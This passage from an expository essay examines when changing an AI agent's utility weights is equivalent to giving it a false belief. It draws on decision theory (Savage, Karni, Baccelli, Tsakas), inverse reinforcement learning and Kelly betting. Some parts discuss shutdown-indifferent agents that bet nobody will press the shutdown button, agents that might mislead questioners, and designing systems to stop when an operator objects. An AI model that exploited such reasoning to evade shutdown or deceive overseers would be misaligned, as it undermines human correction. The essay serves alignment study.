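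To see why, suppose an agent with the original utility function u and a false belief q makes all the same choices as the changed agent. If q(s) is positive, the agent with the false belief uses u alone to rank acts that differ only in state s, including acts that settle the prize in s by lottery. The changed agent must rank these acts the same way, so its utility in s must be u multiplied by a positive weight, perhaps plus a constant. If q(s) is zero, the agent with the false belief is indifferent among these acts. The changed agent must be indifferent too, so its utility in s is constant and the weight is zero.

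A designer can test whether a false belief could reproduce a goal change by using three outcomes, such as $0, $25 and $100. For each state, the designer finds the chance of winning $100 (with $0 otherwise) that the agent likes as much as a sure $25. If Mr Smith's wife lives, that chance is 25/100 = 0.25. If she dies, it is also 0.25 for the downhearted husband (12.5/50), but it rises to 0.5 for the cautious husband (5/10). The ascetic husband prefers $0 to either the gamble or the sure sum. Three outcomes are enough to show that a belief cannot reproduce a change, but a change that passes this test must also pass with every other outcome the agent might face.

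Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) describes what rescaling preserves when utility is a smooth function of money. In every state, the agent ranks amounts, and differences between amounts, in the same order and has the same risk aversion. Economists measure risk aversion by −u″(x)/u′(x), which is how fast the utility curve bends relative to its slope. This measure is zero for both x and x/2, but 1/(2x) for √x. It is also zero for −x, so the designer has to compare the rankings as well to detect the ascetic husband's reversal.

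The result of the test depends on which outcomes are available. As Savage noted, P4 cannot fail if there are only two outcomes, because the prizes can't vary. If the only prizes were $0 and $100, the cautious husband would make the same bets as a man with ordinary tastes who gives his wife's death a probability of 1/11. If a $9 prize were added, the two men would no longer bet alike. A designer who tests a changed agent with a single prize may therefore find a belief that reproduces the agent's behavior in the test but fails to do so when the agent is offered other prizes.

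When the match fails, the agent may still maximise a sum in which each outcome has a separate value in each state. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, found that Savage's postulates without P4 still describe such an agent. The cautious husband is one. Those values are enough to predict his bets, but they don't contain a probability that his wife could use.

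### Three safety changes

Suppose an AI system plans the work of a laboratory that is waiting for a permit, and the designer wants the system to care less about what happens after June. One way is to halve the utility of every outcome if the permit comes after June. This puts a weight of 1/2 on an event that the system cannot influence, so a change in belief can reproduce the effect. If the chance of a late permit is 0.4, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.6 for a permit that comes on time and 0.2 for a late one. The effective probability of a late permit is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the system plans as if delays were less likely than it knows them to be.

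The designer could instead halve the value of any result that arrives after June, regardless of when the permit comes. This changes how the system ranks outcomes within a single state, which no belief about the permit would do. For example, a July result worth 4 used to rank above a May result worth 3, but it is now worth 2 and ranks below it.

But a belief about a possibility that the original list of states left out would reproduce the change. If the system thought there was an even chance of losing all results that arrive after June, and a lost result was worth nothing, it would also value the July result at 2. A failed test therefore shows only that no belief about the listed states reproduces the change, and the designer may still find one that does by adding states.

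Making the system more cautious is different. Suppose it used to value every dollar equally and now has utility √x for x dollars in every state. It can take a sure $36 or a bet that pays $100 if event E occurs, which has probability 1/2, and nothing otherwise. It used to take the bet, because the expected payoff of $50 is more than $36. Now the bet has an expected utility of 5 and the sure $36 has a utility of 6, so it takes the $36.

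Pessimism about E would have the same effect on this one choice. A system with the old utility function takes the $36 if it gives E a probability below 0.36. But the cautious system also refuses to bet on E not happening. A system with the old utility function would refuse that bet only if it gave E a probability above 0.64, so no single belief about E can reproduce both choices.

This system passes P3 and P4 because its new utility function is the same in every state. Savage's method would give the right probability, 1/2, and the new utility function. Passing the postulates shows only that some state-independent utility function fits the agent's choices, so the designer must also check that it is the original one. If the system became cautious only after an alarm, it would violate P4, like the cautious husband.

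Suppose a system values finishing a task at 10 and stopping at 0, and its designer reverses these values for cases in which an operator objects. The changed system prefers "finish unless someone objects" to "finish whatever happens". Under the original utility function, finishing whatever happens is better if the system gives an objection any positive probability, and the two plans tie if it is certain that nobody will object. A false belief can therefore only make the system indifferent to how it responds to an objection, so a designer who wants it to stop when someone objects has to change its goal.

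### Why passing the test does not fix the probability

The downhearted husband satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's theorem assigns him a probability that differs from the one he believes. This can happen because the theorem's probability is unique only if utility is the same in every state.

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli illustrates this with a person who is indifferent between a bet that pays the better prize if E happens and one that pays it if E doesn't. The natural reading is that the person gives E a probability of 1/2, but they may instead give it 1/3 and value everything twice as much if it happens, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. By adjusting the utilities, we can replace any probability strictly between 0 and 1 with any other. We could even say that everyone who satisfies the postulates and has no null states believes all states are equally likely,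 and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to taste.

Ramsey's method has the same problem. Its first step is to find an event with probability 1/2. This step assumes that the prizes are worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens, which the person's choices cannot confirm. The economist Edi Karni calls it a convention to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, because dropping the assumption changes nothing about how anyone chooses.

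A few conclusions about the person's belief hold without the convention. If the person cares which outcome occurs in some event, that event must have a positive probability. If an event is null, its probability can be anything from zero up to, but not including, one, because at one the person would be indifferent among all acts. Baccelli argues in *Expected Utility in 3D* that choices reveal much more about utility than about belief. Outside null events, each rescaled utility function ranks outcomes, and the differences between them, in the same way, and he thinks this is all most decision theorists want from a utility function.

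Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane devised a two-currency example in which neither description of the person looks more natural than the other. In Baccelli's version, a pound is worth one euro if an event E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. Suppose someone who values small sums in proportion to their size is indifferent between receiving a pound if E happens and receiving a pound if it doesn't. If we treat a pound as worth the same either way, this person gives E a probability of 1/2.

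The same bets can be paid in euros, with a pound becoming one euro if E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. The person is indifferent between the two bets, so if we treat a euro as worth the same whether or not E happens, E must be half as likely as its opposite, which gives it a probability of 1/3. The bets satisfy Savage's postulates in both currencies. The person's choices are the same in both, but the probability we get depends on which currency we treat as having a constant value.

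### Savage's small worlds

Savage had found a form of this problem himself. He wrote that a person in principle has only one decision to make, which is how to live, but that people in practice consider smaller problems, which he called small worlds. The value of an outcome in a small world depends on things that the small world leaves out. In Savage's example, a man called Jones may win a sedan, a convertible or a thousand dollars in a lottery. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends partly on whether he can arrange a long vacation somewhere warm.

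Suppose the vacation has a probability of 1/2 and the convertible is worth twice as much to Jones if he gets it. If the only prizes are the convertible and nothing, he will bet as if the vacation had a probability of 2/3. Savage derived the general formula. Let B be an event in the small world, P(B) its true probability for the person, G(B) the average real gain from getting the better of two prizes instead of the worse one if B happens, and G the same average over all states. The probability that the person's small-world bets reveal is

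Q(B) = P(B) · G(B) / G

This is the conversion formula with the average gain as the weight. Q and P agree only if the average difference between the prizes is the same whichever event happens.

Offering Jones cash as well would expose the mistake, provided that cash is worth the same to him with or without the vacation. His bets for cash would imply a probability of 1/2, so P4 would fail. But extra prizes don't always help. For example, Savage described a small world in which every prize is a multiple of a single prize, whose real worth varies from state to state.

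In Savage's example, a point is chosen at random from a square with sides of length one, and the small world records only x, the point's distance from the left edge. Savage didn't specify the prize's worth. If we make it equal to x, the true probability of the left half of the square is 1/2, but the person bets as if it were 1/4. The error is the same for every prize, so all the postulates hold.

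Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the small world's utilities are correct even when its probabilities are wrong. Baccelli describes the same asymmetry. Two prizes of different but fixed worth would guarantee the right probabilities, but Savage admitted that the idea of a prize with a fixed worth "takes the grand world pretty seriously". He thought the risk of being misled in practice was remote, and he trusted bets on numbered tickets drawn from a drum, because the numbers normally don't affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to anyone. But he had no general test, and he called this "ground for caution".

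### Redescribing the outcomes

Savage answered Aumann the same way he had dealt with the bathing suit and the tennis racket. On this view, Mr Smith's outcomes are combinations such as "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived", rather than sums of money, and each can have a utility that doesn't depend on the state. None of the four husbands would then violate P3 or P4, and one could apply Savage's method again with the new outcomes.

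Aumann objected in his letter that one could then construct nonsensical acts, such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". Schipper (2016) quotes this remark in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* and shows how common such acts are. In his example, someone can own a firm or not, and each option yields either $100 or $0. If a state specifies what each option would yield, there are four states and sixteen possible acts, each of which assigns one of the two sums to every state. Only four of these acts make sense, because the others pay $100 in the state where neither option yields it, or $0 in the state where both options yield $100.

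None of the four acts pays the same sum in every state. This is a serious problem because P3 begins with a preference between getting x in every state and getting y in every state. For Mr Smith, an act with the same outcome in every state would have to yield "$50 and she has lived" even if the operation killed her.

Schipper considers three remedies. The theorist can leave out the troublesome states, but that amounts to assuming that the person thinks them impossible. The theorist can allow only acts that make sense, but then any state with a single available outcome is null, whatever the person believes about it. The theorist can also accept the incoherent acts, as people sometimes accept contracts that contradict themselves, but then it is unclear what a choice between them reveals. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues warn that describing states so fully that they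 settle every uncertainty can make the preferences in the theory impossible to observe. They propose using contingencies, which may leave some uncertainty open, so that the person's preferences remain observable in principle.

*Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) argues that it makes no sense to assume the same outcomes are available in every state when someone may die or be seriously injured. It derives probabilities from choices in which the states have hypothetical probabilities, because these choices provide information that ordinary bets don't.

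Baccelli also objects that redescription eliminates every case of state-dependent utility by definition, including the cases that insurance economists rely on. P3 and P4 become true by construction, so they no longer distinguish people who satisfy them from people who don't.

Redescribing outcomes makes the test unusable in the same way. If "finishing despite an objection" is a different outcome from "finishing", the system that stops when someone objects has only acquired new utilities for two outcomes that occur in that situation, without reversing any preference. Distinguishing outcomes more finely makes more goal changes possible, including the one that imitates a false belief about rain by valuing a prize more in wet weather. But if no outcome can occur in more than one state, the designer has nothing to compare across states. The designer therefore needs to decide what counts as the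 same outcome before applying the test.

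## Finding out whether an agent has the unusual belief or the unusual goal

We cannot tell from an agent's ordinary choices whether it has an unusual belief or an unusual goal, and for some purposes that does not matter. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by a neurological illness. She does not know whether he will recover within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he did. An insurer who only wants to know which policies she will buy can pretend that she values money equally either way, but someone who wants to use her opinion as a forecast cannot.

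The numbers come from Tsakas (2023), an earlier version of the paper. The woman is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If she buys it, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. The probability she assigns to his recovery, multiplied by what a dollar is worth to her in that case, must therefore be nine times the corresponding product for paralysis. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 0.9 chance of recovering. If it is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed, she thinks he has a 0.1 chance.

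In general, a rival description of an agent multiplies the probability of each state s by a positive factor g(s) and divides the utility there by the same factor. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so

p(s₁) · g(s₁) + p(s₂) · g(s₂) + … = 1

With two or more states, this single equation has infinitely many solutions. To rule out the wrong ones, an observer has to measure the utilities in some other way or find more equations that the factors must satisfy.

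### Choices under supposed probabilities

An interviewer could ask the woman to suppose that her husband has an even chance of recovering. If she is then indifferent between $1 if he recovers and $81 if he doesn't, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because the supposed probabilities are equal. The insurance policy gave a ratio of 9 to 1 for the products of probability and the value of a dollar. Dividing by 81 gives the odds she actually assigns to his recovery, which are 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1.

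Schmeidler, Karni and Vind built a theory on choices of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983). They required an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. But the theorist has to pick that distribution. If the interviewer had told the woman to suppose a 1/4 chance of recovery, her answers might have implied that a dollar was worth only 36 times as much, and the estimate of her real probability would have been 0.2. Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin made this criticism in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), writing that the system does not guarantee a unique probability because the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary.

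They preferred a system that Karni had devised with David Schmeidler, in which the agent ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as "a 1/4 chance that he recovers and she has $1,000, and a 3/4 chance that he doesn't and she has $5,000". The lotteries vary the chance of recovery as well as the money, so a single set of utilities has to fit her answers under every supposed probability. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later version of the system, also requires her rankings of prizes within each state to match her ordinary choices. Together these conditions yield a unique probability.

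This result requires comparisons across states. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves, for a related model, that comparisons within states determine neither the probability nor the utility.

Karni and Mongin found that the new system can disagree with the standard theorem of Anscombe and Aumann, which is similar to Savage's but uses lotteries as outcomes. The two can disagree even when the agent's preferences appear not to depend on the state. For the woman, the standard theorem would give a probability of 0.9, while the hypothetical choices would give 0.1. In such cases, Karni and Mongin took the number from the hypothetical choices to be the agent's belief.

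The method identifies unique probabilities only for states in which the agent cares which prize it gets, so it does not recover the probability of an event whose weight a designer has set to zero. The evidence is also weaker than evidence from a real bet, because nobody can give the husband a 1/4 chance on request. If the woman's fears affect her answers when she is supposed to assume the 1/4 chance, the fears will appear in the calculation as part of her tastes.

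### Letting the agent influence the event

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed telling beliefs from goals by using situations in which people can change the probabilities themselves. Decision theorists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where generous fire cover can make a homeowner careless. If a probability changes while the value of the prizes stays fixed, an observer gets several equations for the same utilities.

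Baccelli gives a precise condition, his Proposition 1. Different acts give the agent different reasons to use its influence, so each act f comes with its own list of probabilities, one for each state. A rival description must use the same factors for every act, and its probabilities must add up to one for every act. Each act therefore adds an equation:

p_f(s₁) · g(s₁) + p_f(s₂) · g(s₂) + … = 1

Setting every factor to one always solves these equations, because it leaves the original description unchanged. It is the only solution if the agent has as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

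Baccelli gives examples with three states, one in which the agent's influence is too limited and one in which it is sufficient.

| Act | Limited influence | Rival for limited influence | Sufficient influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 |
| Third | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 |

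The agent with limited influence can change the probability of the middle state, but the first state always stays a third as likely as the last. Its choices therefore never show how it weighs those two states against each other. The rival explanation doubles the probability of the first state and halves the utility there, and it cuts the probability of the last state by a third and multiplies the utility there by 1.5. These adjustments are the same for all three acts, so the rival explanation fits every choice.

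For the agent with sufficient influence, clearing the fractions gives

g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ = 6

5g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃ = 8

3g₁ + g₂ + 6g₃ = 10

and the only solution is g₁ = g₂ = g₃ = 1. Even limited influence rules out many rivals. Baccelli mentions one that would have to multiply utility in the first state by 2/3 for one act and by 1/4 for another.

This argument assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not also depend on the act. Otherwise each act could have its own factors, and the original problem would arise for each act separately. Baccelli considers this assumption weaker than Savage's but comparable, since it too goes beyond what the choices show. He also assumes that using influence has no downside for the agent, or at least that every way of using it has the same downside.

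An observer who sees only an agent's bets may also be unable to tell whether the agent can influence the event or is merely optimistic. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, imagines a manager whose recommendations can move the chance of someone's promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. She will recommend the promotion if she bets on it and argue against it if she bets against it, so she gives either bet a 3/4 chance of winning. An optimist with no influence, who judges each bet by the most favourable probability between 1/4 and 3/4, would bet the same way. Baccelli concludes that influence is not generally enough to reveal beliefs. Karni avoids this ambiguity by letting the observer see what the agent does to influence events, but in many real cases such actions are hidden. A designer may also have good reason not to give an agent influence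 over the event it is betting on.

### Adding information

An observer cannot tell from evidence alone whether an agent has an unusual goal or the matching false belief, because the two stay equivalent after every observation. Evidence becomes useful when the observer knows how likely each observation was, or when the agent can also influence events.

In a later paper, Drèze combined the two using the example of a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The states are no storm, a storm with minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely but doesn't change the chance of meeting the storm. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if he sails alone and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with a crew. These two sets of probabilities are not enough to determine three factors.

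The sailor has more lists if he can wait for tomorrow's forecast. Suppose the forecast will show for certain whether the storm is going to cross his route. If it won't, the probabilities become 1, 0 and 0. If it will, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4 if he sails alone, and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 if he sails with a crew. These three lists are independent. A rival description has to match the probability the weather office gives for each forecast, so each forecast adds an equation, as each act did for Baccelli. Drèze admitted that many situations, perhaps most, would not provide enough independent lists.

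Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, used a regatta to show what can go wrong when someone relies on the wrong description. A boat owner hires a skipper, who can train hard or lightly without the owner seeing. Hard training lowers the skipper's utility by 0.1 units. Two other boats are competing, and the prizes are 1,000 for first place and 500 for second. The owner believes that hard training raises the chance of winning from 3/12 to 8/12, and assumes the skipper agrees and cares only about pay.

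In fact, the skipper believes the chance of winning is 0.3 with hard training and about 0.07 with light training, but he values pay four times as much after a win as after coming second. The owner's mistaken description still fits the skipper's preferences, so the owner's contract works as intended.

Then another boat withdraws. The owner updates his probabilities, assumes the skipper shares them, and offers a new contract that pays 143.69 for first place and 137.31 for second. He calculates that this is just enough to make hard training worthwhile. The skipper accepts but trains lightly, because that gives him a utility of 16.591, compared with 16.474 for training hard. The owner expected a profit of 757.6, but by his own probabilities he can expect only about 574 when the skipper trains lightly.

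Karni's figures also show why the two descriptions predict different choices. Under the skipper's true description, the expected utility of his pay is about 1.389 times what the owner calculates if he trains hard, and 1.402 times if he trains lightly. These multipliers correspond to Z in the conversion formula, but the one for light training is larger by enough to outweigh the incentive the owner offers for training hard.

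The example requires an odd skipper. The value he places on pay has to vary with how hard he trained as well as with where the boat finished, by exactly the amount that hides his beliefs before the withdrawal. Baccelli's assumption about acts rules this out. Karni argues that an agent's updating can reveal beliefs that its earlier choices did not. He proved that an agent's actions, its bets and its responses to news together determine its probabilities, provided the possible observations are varied enough and the agent follows Bayes' rule.

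### Betting on something correlated with the event

Tsakas's solution is to ask the woman about something that stops mattering to her once she knows whether her husband has recovered. In his example, the husband may take part in a trial of a promising drug. She knows he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy for the recovery.

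An interviewer offers her bets on the treatment that pay only if her husband recovers. Money is worth the same to her on both sides of these bets, because he has recovered either way, so her choices show what she believes. Suppose they imply a 0.8 chance that he got the drug, given that he recovers. Similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed imply 0.4. If r is her probability that he recovers in the trial, then

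0.8 · r + 0.4 · (1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.25. She therefore gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his getting the placebo and recovering. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her probability of recovery without the drug. Her insurance choice then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

The method depends on several assumptions. The woman must not care which treatment he had once she knows the result, so the drug cannot have worrying side effects. She must accept the stated chance of getting the drug, and the placebo must leave her opinion of his prospects unchanged. Her choices could contradict some of these assumptions but never confirm them. She must also think the drug makes a difference, which her bets can confirm if the other assumptions hold. With more than two states, the proxy must have at least as many possible results as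 there are states.

Tsakas compares this method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption they cannot defend with one about a variable they chose for the purpose. It is easier to believe that the woman doesn't care about the treatment in itself than that she doesn't care about her husband's health. Unlike methods based on influence, this method also works for facts that are already settled.

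A proxy can also give some information about an event the agent no longer cares about. Suppose money would mean nothing to the woman if her husband stayed paralysed. She would then be indifferent between bets that pay only in that case, so the interviewer could not learn the 0.4. But the interviewer could still infer from the 0.8 that r is at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, because recovering with the drug cannot be more likely than getting the drug. She must therefore give paralysis a probability of at least 0.375, even though she bets on her husband's health as if paralysis were impossible.

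In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) showed that how often someone makes each choice reveals both their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities if the observer can compare two situations, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows how the signals relate to the states, one situation is enough. Lu applied this method to bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where similar decisions recur. Tsakas objects that the method needs many independent repetitions, so it cannot reveal what someone believes about a single event, such as an election.

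### Agents that depart from expected utility

All these methods are for an agent that maximises expected utility, and they add other evidence to its ordinary choices. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen shows that ordinary choices can be enough to tell an agent's beliefs from its goals if the agent follows a different decision rule.

His simplest example is a person who buys health insurance but has no idea how likely an injury is, so they judge each policy by the worst possible probability. This person wants to be equally well off whether injured or healthy. Suppose they start with $90 and buy a policy that adds $60 if they are injured and takes away $15 if they stay healthy. They end up with $150 if injured and $75 if healthy, so these two outcomes must be worth the same to them. An expected utility maximiser's purchase would not show this, because a high probability of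 injury would explain it equally well.

Mononen extends the result to a large family of rules, provided the agent is uncertain about the relative likelihood of any two states. He calls expected utility a "knife-edge case" in which identification fails, so the result doesn't help a designer whose agent maximises it. Baccelli reached a similar conclusion about several of these rules, but warned that the sets of probabilities they use may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

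### Asking the agent, or looking inside it

The simplest way to learn what an agent believes is to ask it. The cook with the changed goal and the cook with the false belief should report different probabilities. But Savage distrusted such answers, and an agent may have reasons to mislead the questioner.

According to Baccelli, the decision theorist Robert Nau holds that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, which we can learn about only from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Nau thinks a person's behaviour reveals de Finetti's betting rate, or risk-neutral probability, which combines belief with the value of money in each state. He doesn't regard this as a problem for statistics or decision analysis, because people can reason and choose perfectly well with the combined number.

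Karni insists that the true beliefs matter and offers the regatta as proof. Nau's position is sound as long as the observer only wants to predict bets and the agent cannot change the odds. It works less well when someone wants to combine one person's beliefs with another's values. Drèze mentions the common view that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which is impossible if the doctor can supply only the product of the doctor's own probabilities and utilities. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have them redesigned, but if people think only reckless drivers have accidents, it should give them information.

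A similar dispute appears in the discussion of the forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, which asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values the way they do. One commenter replied that the choice of representation is not very interesting because it doesn't change behaviour. The author answered with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI works out what people would want partly by correcting their false beliefs, while treating their values with much more respect. Such an AI would act differently depending on which part of a preference it counted as belief.

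Looking inside the agent may settle the question if it stores its probabilities and utilities separately and multiplies them when it chooses. A designer could show it some evidence and see which numbers change, since updating by Bayes' rule should change the probabilities but not the utilities. But not every agent has to work this way. One commenter on the forum post considered a dog that has been hurt for barking. The pain may have weakened the connections in its brain that lead to barking, and the commenter saw no distinction there between a changed belief and a changed value. Another commenter thought the dog's dislike of pain had stayed the same and only its expectations had changed. If the first commenter is right, examining the dog's brain would not reveal separate probabilities and utilities.

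### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Machine learning researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function, the counterpart of its utility, from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this work with economists' research on inferring people's preferences from sequences of decisions. The largest real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

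Both fields assume that an agent values an action as follows:

value of action = immediate reward + β · expected value of what follows

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expected value depends on what the agent believes the action will lead to. An observer who changes those beliefs can therefore adjust the immediate reward to keep the total the same. Suppose a traveller's choices show that taking a ferry is worth 7.2 to them, where arriving is worth 10, being stranded is worth 0 and β is 0.9. If they think the ferry arrives four times in five, the later part is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and they have no feelings about the ride itself. If they think it arrives half the time, the later part is worth only 4.5, and they must enjoy the ride enough for it to be worth 2.7.

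Knowing an agent's beliefs is not enough to identify its reward from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a result from earlier work in both fields that shows why. Each situation the agent can be in is assigned an arbitrary number Φ. The reward for each action is then increased by the current situation's Φ minus the discount factor β times the expected Φ of the next situation. Over a long sequence of actions, each subtraction cancels the next addition, leaving only the Φ of the starting situation. Every plan from that situation gains the same amount, so the agent behaves as before, and more data from the same environment cannot reveal which reward is the real one.

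In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended the problem to agents that may not be rational. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), they found that many combinations of a reward and a way of acting on it can explain the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination does not generally identify the true one. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward acts just like one that perfectly minimises its negative. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes adding tasks for which researchers already know the reward, so that they can learn how an agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Other researchers have used such tasks to estimate what people believe about the effects of their actions.

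*Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, also relies on a known reward. In some of the experiments, participants had to decide which of two cages a sample had come from, and the researchers inferred their beliefs from these choices by assuming a known value for a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that participants who were paid for correct answers may have chosen less erratically because the reward mattered more to them, not because their choices were inherently less random.

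If researchers do not know the reward, they can watch the same agent in different environments. Rawat and Rust explain that two suitable environments can determine the reward up to a constant. This works much as Drèze's method does, because the probabilities change while the goal stays the same. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies agents that respond to one another, has a similar condition. Researchers cannot recover the exact reward from a single fixed pair of strategies if the equations connecting the reward to behaviour have more than one solution. The paper therefore aims for a reward that approximately preserves how the agents behave.

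*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of whether any single belief and utility function could explain a model's choices among bets. The test works on a finite set of choices, whereas Savage's conditions concern preferences among all possible acts. But an agent that came to care less about an event could pass as easily as one with a false belief, so this test also doesn't fully separate beliefs from goals.

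An agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore tries to work out which actions the agent might take when conditions change, given all the models that fit its past behaviour. A designer can use this range of possible actions without knowing which model is right, although the range may include several very different actions.

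## Working out the bets the changed agent will take

A designer who has changed an agent's goals knows the weights and does not have to infer them from the agent's behaviour. If the designer also has a good estimate of the probabilities, they can work out in advance which bets the agent will accept and how much it will lose on them.

### The price of a ticket

Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent, whose reward is constant if a coin lands heads, gives heads zero weight. Suppose it is offered a bet that pays it one cent on tails and costs it a million dollars on heads. It accepts, just as an agent certain of tails would. A designer who values every dollar equally expects the bet to lose about $500,000. An agent made indifferent to its shutdown will similarly bet that nobody will press the shutdown button.

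For other weights, consider a ticket that pays 1 if X happens. Let p be the probability of X and w the weight on X, with a weight of 1 if X does not happen, and suppose the agent values small sums in proportion to their size. If it buys the ticket at price t, it gains 1 − t if X happens and loses t otherwise. It breaks even when

p · w · (1 − t) = (1 − p) · t

so the most it will pay is

t = p · w / (p · w + 1 − p)

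This is the effective probability of X. If X has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 2, the agent will pay up to 2/3 for the ticket and will sell one for anything above that. The ticket is worth 1/2 by the original utility, so buying it at 2/3 loses the designer 1/6 on average.

With the same weight, the agent loses more on average of each dollar it bets on unlikely events. If X has a probability of 0.01, a weight of 2 raises the top price to about 0.0198. An agent that spends a dollar on tickets at that price gets back about 50 cents on average, compared with 75 cents if X has an even chance.

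### Dividing wealth at fair odds

How much the agent will stake depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which the price of a small ticket doesn't show. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of decisions, explains why gamblers care about this case. In 1956 John Kelly showed that a bettor who maximises expected log wealth also maximises the long-run growth rate of their capital.

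Suppose the agent has wealth of 1 and must divide it between X and not X, which are equally likely. The odds are fair, so money on the winning side doubles and money on the losing side is gone. If the agent puts b on X, its weighted expected utility is

½ · 2 · ln(2b) + ½ · ln(2(1 − b))

This is highest when b is 2/3. The agent ends up with 4/3 if X happens and 2/3 if it doesn't, exactly as if it had kept two thirds of its money in cash and bet the rest on X. An agent with the original goals would split its wealth evenly and be sure of finishing with 1, whose logarithm is zero. The designer's expected log wealth has therefore fallen to

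½ · ln(4/3) + ½ · ln(2/3) ≈ −0.059

The changed agent has the same amount of money on average, since the odds are fair. But the designer dislikes the pointless risk, which under logarithmic utility is as bad as losing 5.7% of the money for certain. Over repeated tosses, if the designer doubles the agent's utility once for every toss that comes up X, the agent divides its wealth the same way each time. After a hundred tosses, fifty of them X, it has less than 0.3% of what it started with.

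The lecture notes *CS 8803 Sequence Prediction* derive the general rule. Expected log wealth has one part that depends on the odds and another that depends on how the bettor divides the money. The second part is highest when the shares equal the true probabilities. Any other division falls short of the best by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The changed agent's shares equal its effective probabilities, so for a single event with effective probability q the shortfall is

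D(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Putting in 1/2 for p and 2/3 for q gives 0.059 again. The table shows other weights, still with an even chance of X.

| Weight on X | Share staked on X | Wealth if X | Wealth if not X | Fall in designer's expected log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
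| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Weights close to 1 do very little harm. A weight of 1.1 does about a fiftieth as much as a weight of 2. An agent with weight zero on X bets everything against X and loses it all half the time. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain from winning the bet can make up for this.

The calculation also works when the odds are unfair. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), which uses Kelly's model to study how cells cope with changing surroundings, gives a gambler's growth rate as the bookmaker's distance from the true probabilities minus the gambler's own. If a bookmaker who takes no cut offers odds that imply 0.8 for X, the bookmaker's distance is 0.223, so the changed agent's wealth grows by 0.223 − 0.059 = 0.164 per round. The agent profits because 0.8 is further from the true probability than 2/3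 is. An unchanged agent would gain 0.223, so the weight lowers growth by 0.059 per round whatever the odds.

### Losing on average and losing for certain

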